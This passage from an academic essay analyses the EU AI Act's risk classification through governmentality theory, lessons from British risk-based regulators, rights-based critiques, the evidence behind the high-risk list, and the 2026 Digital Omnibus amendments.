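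Better evidence comes from *Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius, 2025), a doctoral dissertation in political science at Vilnius University based on EU strategy documents and interviews with people involved in making AI policy. It uses a related concept from security studies, "riskification", which means presenting a problem as a long-term risk to be managed instead of an immediate threat to be defeated. A Commission representative told Lingevičius that sorting AI into classes was not a scientific exercise but "a political exercise based on some assumptions." A representative in the Council described heavy lobbying over which technologies belonged in which class. A member of the Commission's expert group recalled that the Commission had used a German framework as its main baseline. In that framework, published in 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a five-level pyramid.

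These interviews are good evidence that some of the people involved saw the classes as political decisions, but not that the decisions were arbitrary. The same Commission representative said the team started from the evidence it had collected about where the risk was "most real" and left hypothetical harms for later. The anonymous interviewees may also remember the process selectively.

Lingevičius calls the EU's general approach "technocratization". Officials reuse familiar instruments, such as assessments and advisory bodies, and rely on the authority of experts. They also pass contested decisions to administrators and private firms, which turns a political question about how much risk is acceptable into a technical task. This fits the essay-marking firm well, since its engineers may be the only people who decide what error rate is acceptable. The account is less convincing for the bans,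 which lawmakers decided on themselves, in public.

*Between Duty and Discipline* (Hasib and Eko, 2026), an article in the *International Journal of Communication*, uses the vocabulary of governmentality most explicitly. Hasib and Eko coded the text of the Act and of a United Nations report on AI line by line, looking for themes from Kant's ethics, such as dignity, and for signs of "techno-governmentality", by which they mean government through technology and the governing of technology. They conclude that both documents refer to human dignity but rely on surveillance, classification and statistical risk assessment to manage populations.

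The article offers little support for a reading of the risk classes. In its table of results, the entry on risk-based regulation in the AI Act repeats the entry on privacy word for word and does not mention the classes. The reference list gives the 2021 proposal, but the passages quoted match the 2024 law. Much of the evidence also concerns how governments might use AI to manage people, rather than how the Act manages those who build AI. Hasib and Eko cite the Act's remarks on facial recognition and on software that decides who receives benefits, which are systems the Act restricts. The article is more relevant where it argues that self-assessment and technical standards can replace a judgement about rights with a compliance procedure, but it bases that argument on earlier legal scholarship rather than its own coding.

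### Objections and replies

The insurers Ewald described had tables of accidents, but the people who drew up the AI Act's classes had nothing comparable. They put essay marking in the high-risk class without calculating its risk, and nobody pays premiums into a common fund to compensate pupils who receive the wrong mark. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, argue that the proposed law differed from earlier EU risk regulation because it dealt with threats to human rights that are difficult to quantify, rather than physical dangers that scientists can measure. If risk means what Ewald meant, perhaps the Act governs through something other than risk, even though it uses the word.

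In *Governmentality and the analysis of risk*, O'Malley accepts that it matters whether a government relies on statistics, but he argues that other differences between ways of governing through risk may matter far more to the people governed. His book *Risk, Uncertainty and Government* (2004) discusses forms of government that depend on judgement instead of statistics. Under contract law, for example, business people have long been expected to use reasonable foresight. The AI Act similarly requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The class has the same consequences for the essay-marking firm whether or not the legislature based it on recorded errors.

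This reply defends the general approach but not every use of it. Ewald's account of insurance does not apply directly to the Act, because the Act has no group of people who share the losses. Ewald later wrote about precaution, which concerns dangers that nobody can calculate. Hasib and Eko's phrase "statistical risk assessment" is also misleading about how the Act assigns systems to classes, because statistics matter mainly afterwards, when a provider tests its own high-risk product.

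A more damaging complaint is that the reading would fit any law. A tax return is also a form on which people classify their own income and sign a declaration. If every law is a technique of government, we learn nothing about the AI Act by calling it one. Hasib and Eko's study illustrates the problem because they apply the same label to a binding regulation and a non-binding UN report, and find what they are looking for in both.

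The best reply compares the Act with other laws the EU could have passed. It could have required a licence for each product, as it does for new medicines. It could also have made insurance compulsory and imposed strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if not at fault.

| Way of regulating the essay software | What the firm does before sale | Who mainly judges the risk | What the firm has to become good at |
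|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act | Tests and documents its own product, then signs a declaration | The firm itself | Examining and recording its own work |
| Licensing | Submits evidence and waits for approval | A public authority | Persuading officials |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Buys cover | Insurers, and courts after harm occurs | Keeping expected claims low |

All three are techniques of government in the broad sense, but they work differently and form different kinds of actors. The insurance scheme would be the closest to Ewald's idea of risk, even if the law never used the word. Dean's questions bring out these differences, which the label "governmentality" alone does not show.

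The comparison also makes the reading testable. If the reading is correct, firms will put much of their effort into classification and documentation, redesign products near the border of the high-risk class, and treat harmonised standards as the real rules. If inspectors check most products themselves, or if firms change their behaviour mainly because injured people sue them, the reading misdescribes how the Act works.

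The remaining objection is that a category's history does not show whether the category is good. A town council may set a speed limit of 30 km per hour as a political compromise between a party that wanted 20 and one that wanted 40, and the limit may still save lives. Likewise, the pyramid's German origin and the lobbying over its contents don't show that essay-marking software belongs in a lower class.

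People construct all legal categories, including useful ones such as "adult", but critics sometimes overlook this. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, argues that the Act's label for general-purpose AI constructs a category that may never have been coherent. To show that it is incoherent, a critic would need evidence about the models themselves, for instance that the definition groups together systems with nothing relevant in common.

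People who study governmentality can accept the objection, because they usually aim to show that an arrangement is not the only possible one. But a category's history becomes relevant when its defenders rely on it. The Commission said that its proposal contained a "solid risk methodology" for defining high-risk systems, and Lingevičius found other official documents that called the criteria objective. Anyone who defends the high-risk list on those grounds is making a claim about how officials produced it, and the interviews are evidence against that claim. A defender who instead calls the list a reasonable political judgement can admit the lobbying without weakening the defence, but has to show that the systems on the list do more harm than those left off it.

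## What regulation scholars learned from earlier risk-based regulators

The AI Act's high-risk class has no track record yet, but British regulators began sorting factories, banks and food businesses by risk in the 1980s and 1990s. The scholars who studied these regulators most closely think the method is worth keeping, though they also found that every step involves political choices. The method did not help supervisors foresee the banking crisis that began in 2007.

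### How the method spread

The sociologist Bridget Hutter describes two pressures on British regulators in those decades in *The Attractions of Risk-based Regulation* (2005). Critics accused them of burdening industry, and Parliament passed a deregulation act in 1994. Ministers also wanted to run the civil service more like a business, with performance measures and tighter budgets, a programme academics call new public management. Regulators therefore had to show that they spent their money well and that their rules were worth the cost to firms.

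The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, was one of the first to respond with a theory of risk. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station challenged it to explain its position, it published a document in 1988 on how much risk from nuclear power stations people should tolerate. The document relied on the same idea as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Employers had to spend more on reducing higher risks, and might not have to spend anything on the lowest. In 2000 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), a new regulator for all kinds of financial firms, announced that it would use a single risk-based approach for everyone it supervised.

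Hutter gives several reasons why governments liked risk-based regulation. It resembled the risk management that large companies already practised, which appealed to ministers who admired business. Scores looked objective, so a regulator could use them to explain its priorities to firms that wanted fewer inspections and to campaigners who wanted more. Agencies such as the FSA, which had absorbed several older bodies, needed a common language for staff with different habits. And if something went wrong, officials could say they had followed the model. Hutter worked mainly from regulators' websites and publications, so the account is stronger on how regulators wanted to appear than on what their inspectors did.

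In 2005 the businessman Philip Hampton, who had reviewed inspection and enforcement for the Treasury, recommended that every British regulator adopt the method. The prime minister, Tony Blair, complained in a speech that year that people saw the FSA as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business". According to *From the 'Neurotic' to the 'Rationalising' State*, a study of risk in British government, Blair committed the government to risk-based regulatory action. A statutory code followed in 2007. By 2010 all UK regulators had a legal duty to use risk-based frameworks in everything from collecting data to imposing sanctions, as the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin report in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010).

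Regulators abroad copied the method from Britain and from one another. Australia's banking supervisor built its system from Canadian and British models, and Dutch and Indonesian regulators then adapted the Australian version. Portugal's environmental inspectorate combined an Irish framework with a Dutch one, and the Irish had borrowed from England.

### Five steps and the choices inside them

According to Black and Baldwin, these frameworks all start from risks instead of rules. A regulator usually has more rules than it can enforce, so its staff have always had to choose which firms to visit and which breaches to ignore. A risk-based framework turns this choice into an explicit procedure with five elements.

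The regulator begins by setting its objectives, because a risk is always a risk to something. Statutes seldom settle what those objectives should be. Baldwin and Black's *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* (2016) gives the example of the Dutch environmental regulator, which condensed more than 270 legal tasks into four types of harm. The FSA had to protect consumers but also consider the competitiveness of British finance. A rule that protects savers may lead a bank to move to New York, so officials had to decide how much protection to give up to keep business in Britain.

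The regulator must also set its tolerance for failure, or "risk appetite", which is how much harm it will accept before it acts. The FSA told the public that it could not be expected to prevent every failure of a firm. One of its successors, the Financial Conduct Authority, published thresholds. It does not count total consumer losses below £30 million as a regulatory failure, but it does count losses above £150 million. Between the two, the answer depends on who lost the money. The authority also gives less priority to a large group who lose £100 each than to a smaller group who lose £3,000 each, even if the total is the same. It did not derive these rules by calculation, though they may be sensible. Officials also cannot always keep to the tolerance they have set. During the banking crisis, one financial regulator told Black that "events drive you up the probability curve", meaning that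 a risk seems less acceptable once it is in the news.

Next, officials assess how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. They usually consider the danger of the activity and the quality of the firm's management, which can reduce the danger or add to it. England's Environment Agency gave management fairly little weight, while its Portuguese counterpart multiplied the management score by three to encourage firms to improve. Two equally polluting factories could therefore rank differently in the two countries. When some regulators compared old assessments with later events, they found that their staff had routinely overrated firms' controls by about 30%.

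Officials then turn the assessment into a score or rank. Some use three traffic-light colours, while the FSA had fifteen categories. The score can hide officials' doubts and reflect their judgements about whose losses matter most. The body that regulates solicitors in England and Wales, for instance, gives more weight to bad advice for asylum seekers than to bad advice for companies negotiating contracts. Money can also influence the ranking. Environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland are funded by licence fees, and firms in higher risk categories pay more, so the regulator has a reason not to move a firm to a lower category.

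Finally, the regulator links its resources to the scores. Sending inspectors to the firms with the highest scores can be wasteful, as Black and Baldwin show with two invented companies. Millco has one site and cooperative managers, while Scatterco has many sites and disorganised managers who do not take instruction well. The regulator has £5,000 to spend on one of the companies.

| Company | Risk score now | Score after spending £5,000 | Reduction |
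|---|---|---|---|
| Millco | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Scatterco | 90 | 70 | 20 |

Scatterco has the higher risk score, but the same money removes three times as much risk at Millco. However, a regulator that always chose firms like Millco would give firms a reason to be difficult. Black and Baldwin therefore want officials to assess separately how risky a firm is and how readily it would respond, so that they have to choose openly between targeting the riskiest firms and targeting those where the money would reduce risk most.

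### Why bank supervisors missed the danger

*The emergence of risk-based regulation and the new public management* (Black, 2005) examined the FSA's scoring system, ARROW, two years before the crisis. Supervisors scored each risk on factors for how likely a problem was and how large its impact would be. They combined the two into a measure of the threat to the FSA's objectives and used it to decide which risks to deal with first and how. Hutter observed at the time that the probability factors looked objective but rested on personal judgement, since nobody had developed a shared way to measure them.

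In the years before 2007, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and sold them around the world. This concentrated risk and tied the banks' fortunes together, though regulators believed it made the system safer by spreading the risk over many investors. Baldwin and Black write that the danger in the connections between banks was "simply not recognized", because orthodox financial economists held that the system would be stable if each bank was.

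Correct scores could hide this danger. Suppose a regulator supervises ten banks and correctly estimates that each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing next year. If the banks' troubles are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 100 billion billion. If all ten hold the same mortgage securities, and the same fall in house prices would ruin them all, the chance is 1 in 100. Each bank's score is the same in both cases. A provider that assesses its AI system in isolation could likewise overlook a weakness that other systems share.

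The scoring method was only one cause of the failure. The FSA was responsible for the soundness of individual banks but had no specific duty to keep the whole financial system stable. Its broader "risk map" did include risks to whole industries and risks from the wider economy. But its staff were busy with immediate problems, such as firms that had sold customers unsuitable products, and spent little time on bank failure, which they considered improbable. They relied on credit rating agencies and on the banks' own risk models, some of which they lacked the expertise to check. The government praised "light touch" regulation and divided responsibility between the FSA, the Treasury and the Bank of England. The heads of the FSA and the Bank later told a parliamentary committee that trying to restrain the banks during the boom would have met political and market hostility.

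Black and Baldwin note that Canada and Australia also had well-developed systems of risk-based supervision, and their banks fared far better than those in other Western countries. This is good evidence that risk scoring does not by itself lead to disaster, but much weaker evidence that it protected anyone, since the Canadian and Australian banking systems may have differed from the British one in many other ways.

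After the crisis, financial regulators also tried to assess how an economic downturn would affect a bank and how trouble at a bank would affect the rest of the system. Black and Baldwin reported in 2010 that regulators were making faster progress on the first question than on the second. The second is probably harder, because a supervisor needs information from more than one firm to answer it.

### When regulators manage the risk to themselves

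A regulator that promises to control risks can be blamed when it fails. In *A theory of risk colonisation*, Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006) distinguish societal risks, which threaten the public or the environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the regulator itself, for example through scandal or loss of authority. In their theory, the more openly a regulator sets out how it manages societal risks, the more visible its limits and mistakes become. It then begins to treat criticism as another risk to manage, with similar assessments and records. Each kind of risk management creates more work for the other, and thinking in terms of risk gradually takes over the organisation, a process they call "risk colonisation".

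A rail crash that kills many people at once can ruin a regulator's reputation, while minor accidents that kill as many people one at a time attract little notice. Black and Baldwin, citing other work by Rothstein, warn that a rail regulator may therefore give large crashes more than their share of attention. They also found that some regulators had promoted risk-based methods to their own staff by saying that anyone who followed them would be safe from criticism. Black had already linked these systems to blame. A regulator that announces which risks it will not pursue is also trying to settle in advance what people may blame it for.

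Concern for reputation can make a regulator better at its job. The Irish environmental regulator made odour a priority partly because so many people complained about it, and bad smells are a real nuisance to people who live with them. The UK's pensions regulator asks whether a failure would damage public confidence, which seems reasonable because the pension system depends on people's willingness to save. The rail example is more worrying because fear of blame draws attention away from deaths that inspectors could prevent. The authorities that enforce the AI Act may face a similar temptation, since a chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably make more headlines than a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants who don't know about each other.

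### The assumptions that come with risk regulation

Black, Baldwin and Hutter studied agencies that had already adopted risk-based regulation. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, asks what lawmakers accept when they choose the same approach for AI. Kaminski examines the draft AI Act and several American laws and proposals, and argues that risk regulation comes with "policy baggage", the tools, habits and weaknesses that lawmakers bring over from fields such as environmental and health law, often without noticing.

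Kaminski discusses a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors treated it as an individual wrong and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a video on her phone. Someone who thinks in terms of risk would look at how the whole test was set up. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, although drivers became bored and inattentive when they worked long shifts alone. It had also overridden the automatic brakes that the carmaker, Volvo, had fitted. Volvo's tests suggested those brakes would have prevented the crash 17 times out of 20.

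Kaminski thinks the risk view is in many ways the more accurate one, since it explains why such a crash was likely. But anyone who adopts it tacitly accepts that self-driving cars will be on the roads and that some people will die as a result, which leaves only the question of how to reduce the number of deaths. Kaminski calls this attitude "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Lawmakers try to correct a technology so that people can use it, and seldom ask whether people should use it at all.

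The other assumptions concern knowledge and redress. Risk regulation works best for harms that officials can count, so they may neglect harms they can't. It can also make a policy decision look technical. When American regulators had to judge from animal experiments how much of a carcinogen people could safely eat, they applied a factor of one hundred. The figure looked scientific, but it reflected the regulators' sense of how careful to be. Finally, risk regulation usually doesn't compensate the people it fails to protect. Lawsuits can compensate injured people and show regulators dangers they had missed, so without lawsuits regulators also lose a source of information.

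These criticisms fit the final AI Act unevenly. The charge of techno-correctionism does not apply to the nine banned practices, because lawmakers decided that nobody should use the technology in those ways. It fits the high-risk class much better. The maker of essay-marking software must follow rules on how to develop and document it, but no high-risk duty requires anyone to consider whether a school should let software mark essays. The complaint about redress also holds, because the Act provides no compensation, so a pupil or job applicant who is harmed has to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or defective products.

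### Where the comparison with the AI Act fails

An FSA supervisor could give a bank a worse score than the year before, perhaps because the bank had replaced its risk managers or started a new line of business. In the AI Act, lawmakers instead fixed most classes in advance by a system's type and purpose. A careful firm and a careless firm that sell the same kind of recruitment software are therefore in the same class, whereas a scoring system like the FSA's would score the careless firm as riskier.

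The ranks also have different effects. ARROW mainly helped the regulator decide how to use its own staff and powers, so a wrong score might send a supervisor to the wrong bank. The Act's classes determine what a firm must do by law, whether or not an inspector ever visits. A wrong class therefore imposes years of unnecessary work on every provider of a harmless product, or leaves every provider of a dangerous one without special duties.

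Fixed classes give firms early certainty, and they also prevent a supervisor who is too easily impressed by a firm's managers from lowering its class. But fixed classes change slowly. Black and Baldwin noted in 2010 that a regulator finds it hard to respond to new dangers if it has to wait for a legislature, and they mentioned the EU's institutions as an example. Banning the generation of non-consensual intimate images needed a new regulation, and the Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight listed areas.

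Some earlier regulators, however, also worked with ranks fixed by law. Baldwin and Black point out that environmental statutes in England and Wales divide activities into tiers that require a specialist licence, a standard licence, or only a notification. They found that officials' own risk categories could follow these legal divisions instead of a scientific assessment of the danger. These statutes are a closer precedent for the AI Act than ARROW is, which suggests that the authorities enforcing the Act may also come to categorise AI risks by the Act's list of uses.

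Those authorities will also have to choose which of many providers to inspect. They may well develop their own scoring systems within the high-risk class, and the British experience will then apply to them directly.

### Repairing the method

Some critics reject risk-based regulation altogether. Hutter describes writers who object to putting a price on human life or the environment and think regulators should not tolerate such risks at all. Black and Baldwin answer that regulators cannot inspect everything, so they will leave some risks alone whatever method they use. Under a risk-based framework, they at least have to admit it. In 2016, after years of studying the method's failures, Black and Baldwin wrote that their analysis "does not oppose" it.

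They would repair it through what they call "really responsive" regulation. A regulator should respond to five things: how firms behave and think, the institutions around them, how regulatory tools affect one another, evidence of whether its work succeeds, and change. It should also expect these to matter differently when detecting problems, developing new tools, enforcing rules, assessing its results or revising its approach.

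Two Australian financial regulators show why it matters how regulatory tools interact. One supervised risky firms intensively without using formal penalties, while the other relied much more on deterrence. An Australian lawyer joked that firms gave the first regulator information when it asked, but called their lawyers when the second one did. A risk-based regulator depends on information from firms, so penalizing them can make its next risk scores less reliable.

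Other repairs deal with "model myopia", the tendency to see only the dangers that a scoring system already includes. Hampton recommended some random inspections as a check on the scores, and Black and Baldwin add that inspectors should set the usual assessment form aside during them, or they will find only what it covers. Canada's banking regulator formed a committee during the crisis to look for new risks. Regulators can also compare old scores with what later happened, as those who found the 30% error did. And they can say openly when they have given a risk priority because the public cares about it.

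These proposals are sensible, but each one that relies on an official's judgement gives up some consistency. Governments liked risk scores partly because they expected the scores to make decisions consistent and easy to explain. Black and Baldwin admit that controlling officials' judgement also takes time and money. Their theory is hard to test, because after any failure somebody can say that the regulator was not responsive enough. It needs evidence that regulators who follow it do better than those who don't.

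A regulator cannot always fix the problems in a risk-based system itself. From 2009 Scotland's environmental regulator tried to organise its work around the most serious harms. But air, water, waste and radioactive substances came under separate laws, each with its own permits, and the regulator's income depended on fees under those laws. The Scottish Parliament passed a new act in 2014 to give it more freedom, but EU directives still prevented a fully integrated approach. National authorities under the AI Act will have even less control over its risk classes. They can improve how they choose which providers to inspect and how they inspect them, but if a use is in the wrong class, they will usually have to wait for the Commission or the legislature to move it.

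## Whether harm to rights can be ranked, and who decides the ranking

The regulators that Black and Baldwin studied mostly ranked harms they could count, such as pollution or lost savings. The AI Act also ranks harms to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and there is no agreed way to count those. Some human rights advocates think ranking them is wrong in principle. Other critics accept that somebody has to rank them, but object to how the Commission and the legislature did it.

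### A right is owed to each person

Suppose an employer's recruiters reject 200 of every 10,000 applicants because of their ethnic origin. The employer replaces them with an AI tool that rejects 30 of every 10,000 for that reason. Applicants are better off on average, but each of those 30 people has a right not to suffer discrimination, and fairer treatment of 170 others does not justify violating it. Discrimination law still forbids all 30 rejections. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, however, the provider can record such rejections as a residual risk and sell the tool if it judges that risk acceptable. Rights-based critics object that the Act in effect permits a certain rate of violations.

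Leufer and Hidvegi, in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, contrast the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which they describe as rights-based. They argue that abandoning that model makes the AI Act worse at protecting human rights, and they expect other countries to copy it. Under the GDPR, risk affects which safeguards a firm must adopt, but people's basic rights do not depend on it. They can generally ask to see the data a firm holds about them and have errors corrected. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not help people harmed by a system that lawmakers left off the high-risk list, however serious the harm.

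Gauci (2025), in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, reports a similar argument by the legal scholars Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag, who think the EU uses the language of rights to carry out risk management. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, also criticises the Act for delegating critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress. When two people disagree about a right, an independent judge normally hears both sides. In the recruitment example, the firm that decides whether 30 rejections are acceptable also earns money from the sale, and the applicants take no part in the decision.

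The Act offers some redress. Anyone can complain to the national authority, and a person harmed by a decision based on most kinds of listed high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. Neither right helps much if the person doesn't know that the system treats some groups worse than others.

The principle is harder to defend in its strictest form. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and a state that accepted no wrongful convictions would have to close its courts. EU law allows proportionate limits on most fundamental rights and treats only a few, such as the ban on torture, as absolute. Following the argument literally would also mean banning the tool and returning to the recruiters who rejected 200 people.

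Critics can reply that courts do not set an acceptable number of wrongful convictions in advance, and that they let convicted people appeal. The first point is not very convincing, because a legislature that chooses a standard of proof knows that some innocent people will be convicted under it. The point about appeals is much stronger, so the rights-based case strongly supports outside checks and remedies but gives weaker support to abandoning risk classes.

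### Rights as the yardstick and as the thing at risk

Sociologists of risk can object to the ranking itself. When governments regulated nuclear power, they usually tried to have engineers estimate how likely a serious accident was, and then have politicians decide whether the electricity was worth the risk. The two tasks were never completely separate. In the 1990s, for example, Europe and the United States fought at the World Trade Organization over how much scientific evidence Europe needed before it could ban hormone-treated beef. But people could still argue about the estimate and the decision separately.

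Under much of the AI Act, assessing harm requires value judgments. To estimate how far essay-marking software harms equality in education, somebody must first decide what equality requires and how much it matters compared with, say, faster feedback for pupils. Officials judge a system by the same fundamental rights that it may damage. Whether a system endangers a value therefore depends partly on how people rank their values, which is a political question.

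The high-risk list fits this argument because, although its entries are all plausible, no rule in the Act would allow a reader to work out the list independently. A use is either listed or not, and the Act states no level of risk that decides which. When the Commission compares a new use with the listed ones, it has no set method for weighing a wrongly refused visa against a wrongly refused loan. The Commission, the Parliament and the member states negotiated the original list.

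The standards bodies will make further choices of this kind. Suppose a standard on recruitment software has to define fair treatment of men and women. It could require the tool to select the same share of all male and all female applicants, or the same share of the qualified ones. If a larger share of the women are qualified, an accurate tool cannot do both. A new parliament can reverse an open political decision, but once hundreds of firms have built their tests around one definition, that definition may stay in use for years without most voters hearing of it.

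It is circular to measure harm by the same rights the law protects, but this is less damaging than it sounds. Medicines law does the same with health, and regulators can still compare drugs because doctors agree before a trial begins that a stroke is a bad outcome. The content of a right, by contrast, often becomes clear only when a court decides a case. Ranking harms to rights therefore takes political judgement, but it doesn't follow that all rankings are equally good.

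### Who judges whether a risk is acceptable

The Commission promised that the Act would produce "trustworthy" AI. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) traces how the 2021 proposal came to define that word. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI had not mentioned acceptable risk, but the idea was central to guidelines its expert group had issued in 2019, and the proposal took it up. The proposal banned systems whose risks were "unacceptable" and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". A system that passed this test would count as trustworthy.

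Laux and colleagues think it is a mistake to equate acceptable risk with trustworthiness. A provider can judge on a particular day whether a risk is acceptable, but whether a system deserves trust depends on how the system and the institution using it behave over a long time, and on whether anyone answers for their mistakes. They therefore think it futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it goes on sale.

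People's lack of say over the risks of AI is most serious in public services. Someone who distrusts a shop's chatbot can shop elsewhere, but a person on benefits cannot choose a different welfare office. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods, and the residents had no say in whether its risks were acceptable. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann called a possible harm a "risk" for the person who takes the decision and a "danger" for those who have to live with that decision. Most people affected by high-risk AI face a danger in his sense.

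Laux and colleagues also doubt that certification will make people trust AI. In surveys, people who trust the institutions managing a risk are more willing to accept it, but researchers disagree about which causes which. If trust in regulators comes first, regulators will have to earn it before the AI Act's CE mark can reassure anyone. If people trust regulators because they already like the technology, the mark may make little difference.

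*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* is more sympathetic to the Act and treats the CE mark as a proxy for trustworthiness. People often rely on such proxies, as when they take a lift without inspecting its cables. But the mark is only as reliable as the assessment behind it, and for most listed uses of AI the provider assesses its own product.

The final Act weakens one part of the criticism, because it requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. It also lets authorities act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. The criticism about who judges whether a risk is acceptable still applies.

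### The evidence behind the original classes

The Commission claimed that its 2021 proposal rested on "two years of analysis of evidence". Its sources included an outside study of harms from AI, public consultations, five closed seminars with experts, a literature review and a list of 132 uses of AI from a draft technical report. Grozdanovski and De Cooman tried to check whether this material supported the risk classes. They could not obtain the outside study or the seminars' conclusions, so they analysed the consultations.

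The main consultation ran from February to June 2020 and drew 1,216 responses from 49 countries. About 38% of respondents wanted new legislation, while fewer than 3% thought existing law was adequate. Some 38% agreed that compulsory rules should apply only to high-risk systems, and 27% disagreed. When the Commission asked whether respondents accepted the definition of high risk it had already published, only 22% agreed, 5% disagreed, and 63% gave no answer. In written comments, respondents tended to prefer separate rules for each sector.

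The Commission nevertheless proposed one law for all sectors. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022), in *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, conclude that the evidence they saw did not support this choice. They conclude that it also did not support basing the classes on the Commission's own definition or assuming that the dangers of AI rise in four steps. They suspect that the Commission had already chosen its policy and consulted people mainly to confirm it.

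The figures are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. Among respondents who answered yes or no on the definition, more than four in five said yes. About a third of all responses came from Germany and Belgium, so the sample hardly represented Europe. More importantly, a consultation records what people think, so even if all 1,216 respondents had feared recruitment software, that would not show how often it discriminates.

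The missing study is a better reason for concern. If outsiders cannot read the Commission's main review of actual harms, they cannot test Ebers's complaint that the high-risk list has little evidence behind it. The EU's Court of Justice lets regulators act on inconclusive evidence to prevent harm, so the Commission did not need proof. But Grozdanovski and De Cooman point out that the Court expects regulators to use the best evidence available.

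Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, looks to economic policy to explain what determined the risk classes, if not evidence of harm. According to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act*, the study draws on interviews with policy experts from the Commission and its expert group, and on a full sample of policy documents. Paul, a political scientist, used qualitative methods to examine what officials were doing when they described AI in terms of risk.

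Paul finds that the language of risk let the Commission divide a confusing new field into parts it could regulate. The Commission could ban a few uses that conflicted deeply with European values, promise tight control of some others, and present the rest as a distinctive European product that buyers everywhere could trust. The classes helped build a common European market that could compete with the United States and China.

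This is a plausible account of the Commission's motives, which it hardly hid, since improving the internal market is a stated aim in the Act's first recital. Interviews and documents are a good way to study such motives, but neither the motives nor the lobbying over the list shows that the classes are wrong. If Paul is right, though, the classes could serve their economic purpose without measuring risk accurately, as long as customers and firms believed in them. We would then expect changes to the law to follow changes in economic policy at least as closely as they follow discoveries about harm.

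### Emotion recognition: one technology, several classes

Some AI systems try to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data. The 2021 proposal required those using most such systems only to tell people that the systems were in use, although it classed certain uses by police and border authorities as high-risk. The final Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and generally classes it as high-risk elsewhere.

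A supermarket with a camera that films both a cashier and a customer may not use software to infer from the footage whether the cashier is irritated. It may use the same software on the customer, as long as the system meets the high-risk requirements and the supermarket obeys data protection law.

Recital 44 of the Act gives two reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in education. The science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and power is imbalanced in those settings. The scientific doubts apply equally to emotion recognition used on customers, and psychologists had raised them well before 2021, so they cannot explain why lawmakers drew the line where they did. The imbalance of power is a better explanation, because a cashier can't leave a job as easily as a customer can leave a shop.

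But power does not fully explain the line between banned and high-risk uses. An asylum seeker has far less power over a border official than most employees have over their managers, yet the Act allows emotion recognition in asylum interviews as a high-risk use. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools, but after negotiations with the member states, only the bans for workplaces and schools remained. This result would be hard to derive from any measure of harm to rights, and is much easier to explain as a compromise with governments that wanted to keep the tool.

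Gasiola and colleagues defend the structure of the rule, if not every part of it. In their view, emotion recognition interferes with workers' rights just as severely when its purpose is medical, but that purpose is important enough to move the system from the banned class to the high-risk class. This explains the medical exception well, but explaining the treatment of asylum seekers the same way would require arguing that border control is a weightier purpose than anything an employer might want, and that the software serves it. The doubts about the science make the second claim difficult to defend.

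### The Digital Omnibus as a test

The Digital Omnibus on AI gave the legislature its first chance to revise the classes. If the classes measure risk, one would expect revisions to reflect new information about how much harm AI systems do.

The Commission's proposal, published on 19 November 2025, tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a delay of up to 16 months, according to *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, adds that the proposal left the categories of AI systems and the main duties attached to them unchanged. Some accounts give June 2026 as the adoption date because the Parliament voted for the final version that month, but the regulation's official title, which Gasiola and colleagues cite, carries the date 8 July 2026.

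Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the member states' own lateness a more important reason for the delay than late standards, the best-known reason. Firms can show compliance without a harmonised standard, so the law could have applied before any were ready. But it needed national authorities to enforce it, and many governments had not finished setting these up.

The other reason was competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report that heavy regulation was holding back European technology firms. Supporters of the Omnibus presented it as a way to reduce that burden.

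| Change in 2026 | Main reason | Did it follow new evidence of risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Later dates for high-risk duties | Late standards and national authorities; cost to firms | No |
| Transfer of machinery to its own sector's law | Overlapping rules | No |
| Narrower meaning of "safety component" | Unclear wording that could cover harmless features | No, though it excludes features that do not affect safety |
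| Bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | A gap in the law that abuse had made obvious | Yes |

The bans are the exception. In the winter of 2025–26, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, created large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. In the negotiations that followed, the Parliament and the member states added the bans, which the Commission had not proposed. Lawmakers did not need to estimate a probability, because the harm was already happening and they could see who had suffered and how. This is evidence that the classes can be changed in response to harm, at least when it is visible, widely reported and almost universally condemned. Lawmakers are much less likely to respond in that way when a biased recruitment tool rejects an applicant.

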